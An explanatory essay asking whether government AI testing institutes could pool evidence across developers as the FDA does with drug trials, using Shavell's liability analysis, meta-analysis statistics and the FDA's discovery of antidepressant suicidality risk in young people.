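# Pooling Information Across Firms: Drug Regulators and Government AI Testing

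## What is the claim, and what do drug regulators and AI testing institutes do?

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must give its test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of this material is confidential, so each company sees only its own file and whatever its competitors publish, while the FDA holds all the files. In regulator pooling, a public body combines such evidence to learn what no single firm's evidence shows. Since 2023, some governments have also run institutes that test artificial intelligence (AI) models from several competing developers. It is an open question whether those institutes are in a similar position to the FDA.

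The claim behind pooling is that a body which sees many firms' evidence can know things about risk that no single firm knows, even if each firm knows its own product best. Suppose firms A, B and C each give the regulator part of what they have learned about their own drugs. The regulator has only what A chose or had to send about its drug, so A still knows at least as much about that drug. But A has only what B and C made public about theirs. A finding counts as pooled knowledge if it follows from the three submissions together but not from any one firm's complete records plus the published literature. The regulator fails this test if the submissions leave out what matters, or if any competent reader of the journals could have reached the same conclusion.

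Regulators have made much the same claim about themselves. In March 2004, when applications for new drugs were falling, the FDA issued a report on the problem, *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004). Describing its plans, the agency called itself "uniquely suited" to a major role, citing its "vast clinical and animal databases" and its dealings with all the main players. BioPharm International (2004), a trade magazine, reported that the agency believed its staff could spot problems common to similar products because they had privileged information on failed drugs. Conference slides by Lumpkin (2005) on the same programme likewise attributed regulators' "unique perspective" to the data they see on so many failures. These statements all came from people arguing for a larger FDA role in drug development, and they were more about why drugs fail than about which drugs on the market do harm. They are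 good evidence that regulators believed the claim, but only weak evidence that it was true.

### Liability, regulation and who knows more

How a society should control a risk depends partly on who knows more about it. Under liability, a firm pays after it causes harm, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. Safety regulation acts earlier, by forbidding dangerous conduct or penalising it whether or not harm follows. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the terms on which economists compare the two. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, named four considerations: differences in what the public authority and private parties know, the chance that a party could not pay in full for the harm, the chance that it would never be sued, and administrative cost.

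Two decades later, Shavell (2003) argued in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* that the less the state knows compared with the parties, the later it should step in. A state that has no idea how likely someone is to step on an exposed live wire cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it exposed, but it can make the owner pay after an injury. When the state knows more than the parties, it should step in earlier. Shavell's example is an insecticide that the state knows to cause cancer and a private person does not. The threat of paying damages has little effect on someone who sees no danger, so the state may do better to prevent the insecticide's use.

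An example adapted from the same text shows why. Shavell imagines an act that brings a benefit of 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, twice the benefit, so the act is undesirable. Suppose this person could pay for the harm in full and would certainly be sued for it. If he knows the true odds, he expects to pay 100 and holds back. If he believes the chance is only 2 percent, he expects to pay 20 and goes ahead, foreseeing a net gain of 30. Liability fails to deter him, even though the courts work as they should, because it depends on his own estimate of the risk, which is wrong. A regulator that knows the correct figure can forbid the act, or charge a penalty of 100 for it whether or not harm occurs.

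Shavell used these figures to show what happens when injurers cannot pay. A person with assets below 500 stands to lose less than 50 on average from a lawsuit, too little to outweigh the benefit of the act. A penalty of 100 imposed every time someone commits the act would deter anyone with assets of at least 50. This remedy also depends on the state knowing how often the act does harm, because it needs that rate to calculate the figure of 100.

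Shavell allowed that a regulator might know more about risk than private parties do, but he often assumed the opposite. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about risk, while liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. When he later explained why societies regulate foods, drugs and nuclear reactors in advance, in a discussion he called "frankly conjectural", he relied mainly on the size of the possible harm relative to firms' assets and on the difficulty of tracing harm to its source. He did not suppose that a regulator understands a drug better than its maker does. Even in the insecticide example, the state need only know more than the person whose conduct it wants to change, not more than the manufacturer.

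Pooling is one way the state could come to know more than the manufacturers too, even if they are careful and its officials are not exceptionally talented. Each firm reports on its own product, so the regulator ends up with a collection of information that nobody else has. The state could gain the same advantage in other ways, such as research in public laboratories, but pooling is a result of regulation itself. The advantage is also limited. If pooling reveals dangers shared across products but little about what is peculiar to each one, then on Shavell's reasoning it strengthens the case for early intervention against the shared dangers and does not change the rest of the comparison.

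### How a drug reaches the market

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after testing it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, opens with this episode and describes how Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required firms to show that a drug works. A history of the FDA by the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research organisation, adds a 2007 law that required the agency to share the analysis behind its approvals and companies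 to share some of their data with the public. The 2007 law matters for pooling because a firm's rivals can read any results it publishes.

The company, known as the sponsor, does the testing. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the sequence. After laboratory and animal studies, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, which asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. It then runs clinical trials in three phases, each with more participants than the last. If the results are good enough, the sponsor compiles the data and its analysis into a new drug application. FDA staff review whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is worded appropriately, and whether the manufacturing is adequate.

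The label is the official description, written for doctors, of what a drug is for, how to prescribe it and what harm it may do. It can change after approval, because trials are too small and too short to reveal every danger. The FDA therefore monitors a drug for as long as it is on sale, using further studies as well as reports of suspected harm from companies, doctors and patients.

The order of these steps determines what the agency has in its files. Since a sponsor needs permission before its first human trial, the FDA learns of drugs that never get as far as an application, including many that companies quietly abandon. Rivals may never hear of these drugs. But the sponsor designs and runs the trials, so the FDA mostly works with what the sponsor thought to measure. If no firm asked trial participants about a certain symptom, the FDA will not find it, however many submissions it has.

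The FDA approves drugs one at a time, but its reviewers also look at information from outside the application. Citeline's *FDA Often Looks Outside The Application, Review Documents Show*, a trade-press article on drug reviews profiled in 2013, gives the example of reviewers guiding trials to look for safety signals associated with a drug's class. A signal is a first indication, not yet proof, that a product may cause a harm. Such outside knowledge can come from published trials as easily as from a competitor's confidential submission, so the example shows that reviewers draw on knowledge of other products, but not how much of that knowledge only the FDA could have.

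### What a government AI testing institute does

A government AI testing institute is a public body whose technical staff test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The United States has CAISSI, a testing centre at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology that was earlier called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. Developers let these institutes test some models before general release. Institute staff run tests themselves, whereas FDA reviewers mostly read about trials that others ran. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator consents based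 on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Neither institute has that power, so a developer can release a model without its consent.

The balance of knowledge in AI seems at first to support Shavell's argument for waiting until harm occurs. Much of the most advanced work happens inside private companies, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that this can leave policymakers and the public with significant information gaps. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an "enormous asymmetry" in knowledge between the leading developers and nearly everyone else, including regulators and academic experts.

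Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, nonetheless concludes that AI needs regulation before harm occurs. He gives two main reasons. Liability can discourage developers from investigating their own models' risks and disclosing what they find, even though society relies on them to discover those risks. And some possible harms are so large that paying for them would bankrupt the firm, so the threat of liability doesn't make it careful enough. Neither reason requires the state to know more than developers do. If an institute could learn something from several developers' models that no developer could learn alone, that would be a separate argument for public involvement, and it would weaken the usual objection that officials know too little to be useful.

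### Receiving, combining and acting

Whether pooling works in a given field depends on whether the body doing it receives the evidence, is allowed to combine it, and can act on what it finds. These three questions are easy to confuse when the FDA is the only example considered.

The law largely ensures that the FDA receives information from firms, because a sponsor that submits nothing cannot sell its drug. The AI institutes depend on the access that developers give them. Ramakrishnan observes that private testing organisations rely on the voluntary cooperation of the leading developers, and so have strong incentives to avoid anything that might jeopardise their access. A government institute that depended on goodwill would face some of the same pressure, though it has a different standing and other allies. A body may also receive only part of the information, such as every firm's best product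 but none of the failures, or every firm's summary but no raw data.

The law can limit how a public body uses the information that firms submit to it. Submissions contain confidential commercial information, meaning business data, including trade secrets, that a public body may hold but generally may not disclose. A legal system can let an official compare two firms' files to look for a danger, which discloses nothing, but forbid the official to tell one firm what the other's file contains or to approve one firm's product based on the other's trials. Even where the law allows pooling, if firms measured different things in different ways, their evidence may be impossible to combine usefully.

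The FDA and the AI institutes differ most plainly in their power to act. The FDA can refuse an application or require a warning on the label. An institute with no say over release can still inform the developer, its own government or the public. Shavell noted that the state has no reason to step in early if it can simply tell people about a danger, though communication is sometimes costly or impossible. In the example with the mistaken firm, telling the firm that the true chance of harm was 10 percent would restore the deterrent effect of liability, but only if the firm believed the figure and had assets of at least 500. With less than that, its expected payment would be smaller than the benefit of 50. If the harm would far exceed anything the firm could pay, as Ramakrishnan fears in the case of AI, the firm might accept the figure and release the model anyway.

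## Why could a regulator know more than any single firm?

The FDA made the claim most fully in its 2004 report *Innovation or Stagnation*, often called the Critical Path paper. It argued that industry scientists often lack information about products other than their own company's, and that academic researchers cannot fill the gap because much of the evidence is confidential. Since the details of most failed programmes could not be made public, the agency said it had "the only broad, cross-cutting knowledge" of how certain experimental products fail.

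The FDA also described how it could share this knowledge with firms without disclosing proprietary details from any one application. Reviewers drew on all the other applications when advising each developer, and the agency could publish guidance for the whole industry when a problem kept recurring.

A regulator might know more than any single firm for four reasons: it has more data on rare harms, it can compare products, it sees failed and unpublished work, and its reviewers develop judgement over many applications. Only some of these advantages depend on confidential files.

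### More data on rare harms

A trial large enough to show whether a drug works may be far too small to reveal an uncommon harm. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a certain harm during a trial, from 2 percent of patients on a placebo (a dummy treatment) to 4 percent of patients on the drug. With 95 people in each group, about two people on placebo and four on the drug would suffer that harm on average. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, or hide it.

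By the usual convention, a result counts as statistically significant if a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise less than 5 percent of the time with a harmless drug. How often the trial passes this test depends on its standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically strays from the true one:

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 95] ≈ 0.0247, or 2.47 percentage points

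To detect the harm, the trial must show a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.8 points. The true difference is only 2 points, so the trial's estimate must be at least 2.8 points too high, which happens about 12 percent of the time. Any trial that detects the harm will therefore report more than twice the true difference.

Pooling 24 such trials puts 2,280 people in each group, and about 46 on placebo and 91 on the drug come to harm. The standard error shrinks by a factor of the square root of 24, to 0.50 points, so an observed difference of 1 point is enough to detect the harm. The pooled analysis detects it about 98 percent of the time.

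Firms can pool their own trials too. If six firms had each run four of the 24 trials, a firm that combined its own four would detect the harm about 37 percent of the time. On average, about two of the six firms would find a significant excess and four would not, and each would have some reason to trust its own result. Someone with all six firms' data could resolve the disagreement by combining all 24 trials.

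These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough when so few cases are expected in a trial. Tests designed for small counts would miss the harm in a single trial even more often. The calculation also assumes that researchers count the harm in the same way in every trial and that every drug doubles the risk. The FDA could assume neither when it looked for suicidal thoughts and behaviour in trials of antidepressants in young people.

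A regulator can sometimes arrange to combine companies' trials before they begin. In 2004 the FDA described the case of digital mammography, which records breast X-rays electronically instead of on film. Showing that it was more accurate than film would take a study of 40,000 patients, more than any company could manage. The agency proposed that four companies each study 10,000 patients under a common protocol, and the National Cancer Institute agreed to conduct the study. The pooled results would test the technology, and each company could use them for its own machine. The study measured a benefit rather than a harm, but the statistical problem was the same.

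### Comparison between products

When a drug seems to cause harm, its maker often cannot tell from its own data whether the problem is specific to that drug or common to its class. *Exploring adverse drug events at the class level* gives two examples from drug labels. The antidepressant citalopram carries a warning about a disturbance of the heart's electrical rhythm, but sertraline, an antidepressant of the same class, does not. The label of the antibiotic minocycline warns that its whole class, the tetracyclines, can permanently discolour developing teeth. To decide whether a warning should cover one drug or the whole class, safety officials need information on the other drugs in the class. The decision matters to patients because switching to a similar drug helps only if that drug does not carry the same risk.

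Pooled results can also clarify whether a harm comes from the drug's class, the dose or the length of treatment, according to *Drug-induced adverse events in modern pharmacotherapy*, a review of drug safety research. A firm that tested only one dose for eight weeks cannot tell which, but a regulator may be able to if other firms chose different doses and durations.

Once drugs are on sale, outside researchers can make the same comparisons from published trials and reports of side effects. The regulator's advantage should be greatest while several firms are still developing similar drugs and only the agency can see all their results.

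### How far pooled results apply to the next product

The calculation with 24 trials treated the drugs as equally harmful. Real products differ, and those differences limit what pooling can teach. Suppose k firms each supply one estimate of the extra risk from their product. Each estimate is subject to chance error, with variance s². The true risks also vary from product to product around a common average, with variance t². Statisticians call this second source of variation heterogeneity. If the errors are independent, then:

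- variance of the pooled mean = (s² + t²) / k
- variance of a prediction for the next product = t² + (s² + t²) / k

As more firms submit data, the uncertainty about the average shrinks towards zero. But the variance of the prediction for the next product never falls below t², because that product could still differ from the average even if the average were known exactly. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, wrote that reporting only the average is highly misleading when effects vary, and that predictions for a new study are potentially the most relevant result of such an analysis.

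The table below applies the formulas to the earlier example. Each firm has one trial with a standard error of 2.47 points, and the true excess risk varies between products with a standard deviation of 1 point. The entries are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Number of firms | Uncertainty about the average product | Uncertainty about the next product |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
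| 24 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
| 240 | 0.17 | 1.01 |

Pooling reports from 240 firms instead of 24 removes about two-thirds of the uncertainty about the average excess risk, but only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the next product's. Even with all 240 reports, if the average is 2 points, the next product's true excess risk could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 4 points.

In practice the analyst also has to estimate t², and a handful of firms gives only a poor estimate. Higgins and colleagues proposed a wider interval to allow for this and tried it on 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The average deficit was clearly above zero, with a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations. The interval for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so the true deficit in that study could be zero.

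Pooling can also improve the estimate for a product already in the files. The best estimate is a weighted average of the product's own result and the average across products, with a weight of s² / (s² + t²) on the average across products. In the example this weight is 6.1 / (6.1 + 1), or 0.86, so other firms' results should count for most of the estimate and the firm's own small trial for only 14 percent. A regulator could therefore estimate a drug's risk better than its maker can, even if the maker has handed over everything it knows. If the firm had run 24 trials of its own, the weight on the average across products would drop to about 20 percent.

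This argument assumes that nobody had reason beforehand to think the product was safer or more dangerous than the others. A firm that knows something unusual about its molecule should give its rivals' results less weight. Pooling is therefore most informative when the products are similar and each firm has little data of its own.

### Sight of failed and unpublished work

In 2004 the FDA cited an estimate that a new medicine entering its first human trials had an 8 percent chance of reaching the market. Much of what the agency sees therefore concerns drugs that companies abandon, often quietly.

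The FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter when it finds an application too deficient to review. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), FDA staff examined 103 of these letters and found that applicants had publicly disclosed only 16. The letters gave 644 reasons for refusal, mostly scientific deficiencies, and the applicants disclosed 35 of them. A competitor about to repeat one of these mistakes would usually have had no way to learn of it.

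For drugs that do reach the market, researchers have compared the FDA's account of trials with the version in medical journals. To win approval, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, so the agency's reviews cover nearly all of them. *Dangerous Times* (Kapczynski 2018) cites a comparison of 74 trials of older antidepressants. The FDA had judged 51 percent of them positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo, but 94 percent of those published in journals looked positive.

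The gap has since narrowed. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's conclusions, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 percent). For the older drugs, that share was 11 percent.

Selective publication also distorts comparisons between drugs. According to *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*, the share of older trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67 percent for bupropion. Every drug looked less effective in the FDA's data than in the journals, by 10 to 41 percent depending on the drug. Funnel plots, the usual graphical check for missing studies, did not reveal the problem, so someone ranking the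 drugs from the journals would have had no obvious warning that the ranking was unreliable.

These comparisons show that the FDA sees more than journal readers do, though they concern benefits, not harms. But the researchers used reviews that the agency releases after approving a drug, and rival firms can read those too. Kapczynski notes that outsiders do not routinely get the trial protocols, the companies' detailed reports or the underlying data. The FDA's private knowledge comes mainly from that material and from the files on drugs it never approved.

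A regulator has to analyze the files it holds to learn from them. The 2004 report mentioned data stored in "millions of pages of FDA files". According to the report, many companies had recently tested their drugs in children, and each trial had been informative about one drug, but a combined analysis of these trials was still an opportunity for the future. In another area, the FDA had already mined its databases to build software that flags parts of molecules likely to be toxic.

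### Reviewers' accumulated judgement

Some harms, such as severe liver injury, are so rare and so specific to one drug that adding up cases across firms helps little. The FDA's guidance for firms, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), says that most drugs withdrawn for severe liver injury had caused death or a liver transplant in no more than about 1 in 10,000 patients. A typical application covers 1,000 to 3,000 people. Even among 3,000, a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 has only about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once.

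FDA staff therefore look for milder signs that predict the severe injury. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, but many drugs raise these enzymes without doing serious harm. Tacrine, for instance, raises them in up to half of patients. A firm that knew only its own drug might be needlessly alarmed by such a result, or wrongly reassured by a lower one. A more important sign is the liver also losing its ability to clear bilirubin, a waste pigment. Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, had observed that 10 to 50 percent of patients with both drug-induced liver damage and jaundice died.

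The agency used this observation for years as a working rule, informally called Hy's Law. A trial participant counts as a case if liver enzymes reach at least three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin exceeds twice its limit, with no sign of blocked bile flow and no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis. The drug should also raise enzymes more often than the comparison treatment. Severe injury then occurs at roughly a tenth of the rate of such cases.

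Trials of dilevalol, a beta blocker, produced two cases among about 1,000 people, which implies roughly one severe injury for every 5,000 patients. The United States did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injury. Trials of another drug, tasosartan, produced a single case, after which the FDA asked for much more trial data and development ended.

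Zimmerman had published his observation, so the original idea did not come from confidential files. The agency contributed by applying it to many firms' drugs, including some that failed, and then telling the whole industry. Studies in Spain and Sweden later supported the rule: about 10 percent of patients with drug-induced liver injury and jaundice or raised bilirubin died or needed a transplant. But the FDA said it could not give precise figures for how often the various warning signs mislead. When a firm abandons a drug after one case, as happened with tasosartan, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Whether reviewers with wider experience make measurably better decisions is a separate question.

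### The FDA as a producer of information

Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, argues that the FDA's central role is to get evidence about drugs produced in the first place. She considers this role, together with checking the evidence, a stronger justification for drug regulation than two common ones, which are protecting patients from dangerous choices and certifying quality for buyers who cannot judge it themselves.

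She argues that a company with a patent profits from good news about its drug, since nobody else can sell it. Bad news costs the company money, so it has a strong incentive not to look for any. A rival could pay for a trial to expose a danger in the drug, but every other rival would share the benefit, so each has reason to wait for someone else. The FDA's power to keep a drug off the market changes these incentives.

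Kapczynski builds on the work of Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), Eisenberg argued that some drug rules make more sense as ways to motivate research than as ways to protect health. For example, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not approved, but the maker may not promote it for that use. This rule seems odd as a way to protect patients, but it makes sense as a way to push the maker into running a trial, which it can afford to do.

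This argument would apply even if the industry had only one firm. But it matters for pooling because if firms could submit only what suited them, combining their submissions would give a precise but biased result.

Eisenberg also criticised the FDA for enforcing the secrecy of trial data. Her criticism raises the possibility that the regulator may know more partly because the law stops anyone else from seeing the data. If all the data were public, universities and rival firms could combine it themselves. Kapczynski also wants more openness, but she doubts that it could replace a regulator. Her main example is Tamiflu, an influenza drug. Cochrane, a non-profit group that reviews medical evidence, published a largely positive assessment and then learned of possible problems in unpublished trials. Cochrane needed four years and a public campaign to get the full data from Roche, the manufacturer.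 It then reversed its earlier findings and recommended further study, but it had no power to make Roche do it.

The FDA can require firms to answer its questions, and it has the staff to analyze the answers. One drug application ran to 417,000 pages, and the agency's office for new drugs employed more than 1,000 people when Kapczynski wrote. After concerns arose about the diabetes drug Avandia, the agency checked individual records, collected more data on hundreds of trial participants and found deaths that nobody had recorded. Publishing the data would remove only the part of the regulator's advantage that comes from secrecy, because it would still have its legal powers and expert staff.

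The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a project that Kapczynski advised, applies her argument to AI. It suggests that requiring firms to produce evidence could make a secretive industry easier to understand, much as it did with drugs. But it finds that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications of AI. Regulators may be unable to list the possible harms of a general-purpose model in advance, and so may not know what evidence to demand.

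### What doctors and firms know

Critics of the FDA reply that the most useful knowledge never reaches a central agency. The physician Jerome Arnett and Gregory Conko make this objection in *FDA's Bad Medicine*, published in 2008 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that the FDA may know a drug's average effects on thousands of users, but it knows nothing about an individual patient's physiology. In their view, doctors can best advise patients on whether a drug is suitable because they know them. They add that the public blames the agency for approving risky drugs but never for delaying good ones, which makes it too cautious.

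But doctors' knowledge does not replace pooled evidence. The drug described earlier raises a risk from 2 to 4 percent. A doctor who prescribes it to 50 patients will see about two of them harmed, when about one would have been harmed anyway. The doctor cannot detect the pattern from those patients, however well he or she knows them. Doctors also cannot always tell who is vulnerable. In 2009 the FDA reported that researchers had found no genetic or other characteristic that reliably predicted which patients would suffer severe liver injury from a drug.

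The objection is stronger when applied to decisions about how to act on the evidence. Patients differ, as products do, and an average risk can obscure a group for whom the drug is well worth taking. That is a reason to give doctors the pooled findings and let them decide in more cases, but it doesn't show that they could have produced the findings on their own.

Firms also know things that the regulator does not, since they run the trials. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that researchers design trials mainly to show benefit and give less attention to safety. In one serious case, scientists at Merck raised the possibility of heart problems with its painkiller Vioxx early on, but Merck designed none of its studies for approval to assess that risk. The drug was on sale from 1999 to 2004.

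If every firm's trials miss the same symptom, pooling them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The calculated precision of the pooled mean keeps rising as trials are added, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. Higgins and colleagues quote a warning that this assumption "deserves extreme caution" when the errors are systematic.

The best reply is that a regulator can require firms to look for risks. Merck had to run new studies when it sought approval for another use of Vioxx, and Kapczynski says this process pushed the company to examine serious heart problems. She acknowledges that the FDA has not always managed to police such gaps. The Vioxx case supports both points, because the agency's power helped expose the danger, but only after the drug had been sold for years.

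### When the regulator is wrong

An error in a regulator's guidance can mislead every firm that follows it. The FDA observed in 2004 that companies often use its standards to plan their development programmes, and cited HIV drugs as a success. The agency brought together those who held the relevant data, and came to accept measurements of immune cells, and later of virus in the blood, as evidence that a drug worked. Some drugs then went from first human use to market in as little as three and a half years. If those measurements had been poor guides to patients' health, accepting them could have led the agency to approve a series of ineffective drugs.

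A standard that is too strict could do similar damage by stopping good drugs, and that damage would be harder to notice. Firms using their own judgement might make more mistakes in total, but they would make different ones, and comparing their results might show who was wrong.

One partial safeguard is that FDA guidance is not binding. The liver guidance lets firms use another approach if it satisfies the law, although a company that needs the agency's approval has an obvious reason to follow its advice. Having more than one regulator is a stronger check. The FDA lists three drugs, ibufenac, perhexiline and alpidem, that the United States did not approve because their use in Europe had revealed liver damage. The different decisions produced evidence about which was right, but some European patients were harmed.

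## How did the FDA find the suicide risk of antidepressants in young people?

On 15 October 2004 the FDA ordered companies to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to the labels of antidepressants. In trials, suicidal thoughts or behaviour (suicidality) had been about twice as common among young people taking the drugs as among those taking placebos, though nobody in these trials died by suicide. The FDA found this by combining trials from several competing companies, so the case is a good test of what regulators can learn by pooling.

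Most of the drugs were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), such as fluoxetine, sold as Prozac. Psychiatric News reported in March 2004 that the FDA had looked for a link with suicide in adults in 1991 and found too little evidence of one. Most of the trials in children came later, after Congress let the FDA give companies extra time without competition in return for such research. Thomas Laughren, who led the agency's psychiatric drugs team, told the FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004), a public hearing before outside experts, that companies earned the extra time whether a trial succeeded or failed.

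### An odd label in the paroxetine trials

The case began with paroxetine, an SSRI that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil. An FDA reviewer reading the company's trials in children noticed that GlaxoSmithKline had grouped possible suicidal behaviour with other events under "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods. The FDA asked which events the category included. Regulators in the United Kingdom, who were reviewing the same drug, also saw a possible suicide risk and shared their concerns with the FDA.

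In May 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave both regulators figures from three trials in depressed children. In one of them, study 329, 6 of 93 patients on paroxetine had a possibly suicide-related event, compared with 1 of 88 on placebo. The rates were nearly equal in the other two trials. Study 329 was weak evidence by itself, because even if paroxetine were harmless, the seven events would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 12 percent of the time by chance.

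The UK regulators nonetheless warned doctors strongly against prescribing paroxetine to anyone under 18. They saw little or no evidence that it helped depressed children, so even an uncertain risk outweighed the benefit. In June 2003 GlaxoSmithKline wrote to all British doctors to discourage its use in this age group, according to *Efficacy and safety of antidepressants for children and adolescents*, a review in the *BMJ*. The FDA also recommended against giving the drug to depressed children, though *Psychiatric News* described the FDA's warning as less severe.

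GlaxoSmithKline had held these results for years. A 2001 journal article presented study 329 as a success, although paroxetine had failed on the trial's main measure. RxISK, a website critical of the drug industry, quotes a company document in which staff wrote that "the good bits of the study would be published". The phrase is good evidence that the company meant to publish selectively, but it doesn't show whether anyone there had added up the suicidal events before regulators asked about the label. New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud in 2004, and the settlement gave outsiders access to the data. According to RxISK, researchers who reanalyzed the data in 2015 found no benefit from paroxetine and about three times as many suicidal acts as the original article had reported.

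### The request to other companies

The FDA already had trials of eight similar antidepressants in children. Its staff had reviewed them over about three years and noticed that companies coded side effects differently, but they were not concerned about suicidality until they looked at paroxetine. Nobody had thought to do a pooled analysis, although the agency had most of the evidence it needed for one.

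In July 2003 it asked the makers of the eight drugs to count suicidal events as GlaxoSmithKline had done, by searching their databases for certain terms and reading through the serious cases by hand. The results were mixed:

- In two trials of venlafaxine, patients on the drug were about five and eight times as likely as those on placebo to have a suicide-related event. Wyeth, its maker, voluntarily changed the label to advise against using it in depressed children.
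- In three trials of fluoxetine, the rates were about equal.
- Sertraline, citalopram, nefazodone and mirtazapine each had more events than placebo in at least one trial, but trials of the same drug disagreed.

That October the FDA extended its caution to all the newer antidepressants and asked companies for records on each patient. It then worried that the first search had missed some events and requested a broader one.

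### Mosholder's analysis

Andrew Mosholder, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, went ahead without the new data and combined the counts companies had sent in response to the July request. His report covered 22 trials, 4,250 children and seven drugs, according to California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children*.

To leave out trivial incidents, Mosholder concentrated on events that were life-threatening or put the patient in hospital. He found 54 among children on the drugs and 24 among those on placebo. Since some children stayed in treatment longer than others, he divided these counts by patient-years, where one patient-year could be one patient treated for a year or two patients treated for six months each:

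- on a drug: 54 / 407 ≈ 0.133 events per patient-year
- on placebo: 24 / 350 ≈ 0.069 events per patient-year

The first rate is about 1.9 times the second. Mosholder concluded that the drugs increased the risk.

Mosholder expected to present this finding to the FDA's advisers on 2 February 2004, but his managers did not allow it because they considered the work preliminary (California Healthline, *Wall Street Journal Examines Controversy at FDA Over Report on Antidepressant Use*). He spoke instead about the side-effect reports the agency received after drugs went on sale. Republican leaders in the House and Senate opened investigations. In July a patients' rights group published his report along with internal memos (Lenzer 2004, *Secret US report surfaces on antidepressants in children*).

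Russell Katz, who directed the FDA division responsible for these drugs, defended the decision at the September hearing. He said the agency could not yet be sure that the events companies had called suicidal really were. An unreliable analysis might have made safe drugs look dangerous or dangerous ones look safe, and either mistake could have been disastrous. That was a good reason not to base a final decision on Mosholder's figures, but a weaker reason to keep his conclusion from expert advisers, who saw the underlying counts and could have weighed its flaws themselves.

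In February the FDA's advisers recommended a stronger warning, partly because of testimony from bereaved families. Despite the dispute, the agency announced new label language for ten antidepressants in March. It asked doctors to watch patients closely for worsening symptoms but did not attribute the danger to the drugs. Mosholder finally presented his analysis in September, to applause.

### Sorting the events again

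Katz was right to doubt the labels. One company had recorded a girl slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. In another trial, a child stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil after struggling with a test, and this was recorded as an accidental injury. Doctors running the trials had classified one ten-year-old's suicide attempt as a personality disorder and an impulsive overdose as a medication error.

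Such mistakes matter even if they are equally common in both groups of a trial. Suppose two equally dangerous drugs each raise the rate of real suicidal events from 2 percent to 4 percent. Firm A also counts trivial incidents, which happen to another 2 percent of patients with or without the drug. It reports 6 percent on the drug and 4 percent on placebo, a ratio of 1.5. Firm B leaves these incidents out and reports a ratio of 2. Firm A's drug looks safer only because the firm was less careful. A firm that misses half of the real events in both groups still gets a ratio of 2, but with half as many cases, chance is harder to rule out. More trials would make up for the missing cases, but they wouldn't correct Firm A's ratio.

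The FDA therefore turned to Kelly Posner and her colleagues at Columbia University, who recruited nine outside experts on suicide. The experts read accounts of 427 events. These included the cases that companies had already flagged and, to catch any they had missed, all accidental injuries and serious side effects. Three experts judged each event independently, without knowing the drug, the company, the patient's diagnosis, how the company had classified the event or whether the patient had received a placebo. They could infer from the circumstances that a patient had intended to die, but only if this seemed probable, not merely possible.

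The experts sorted suicidal events into attempts, preparations for an attempt, and suicidal thoughts, which together made up the FDA's main measure. They put self-injury with unknown intent in a separate category, which the agency used to check how much the result depended on doubtful cases. At first, the three experts each gave a different answer on only two events, and in 59 more cases one disagreed with the other two. They settled these cases by discussing them over the phone. FDA scientists then classified some of the events themselves to check that other people using the method would get similar results.

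The Columbia group disagreed with the companies on only 40 of the 427 events. It identified 26 possibly suicidal events that companies had missed, 13 of them suicidal thoughts, and removed 12 that they had wrongly included. The other two were self-injuries without suicidal intent that companies had labelled as something else.

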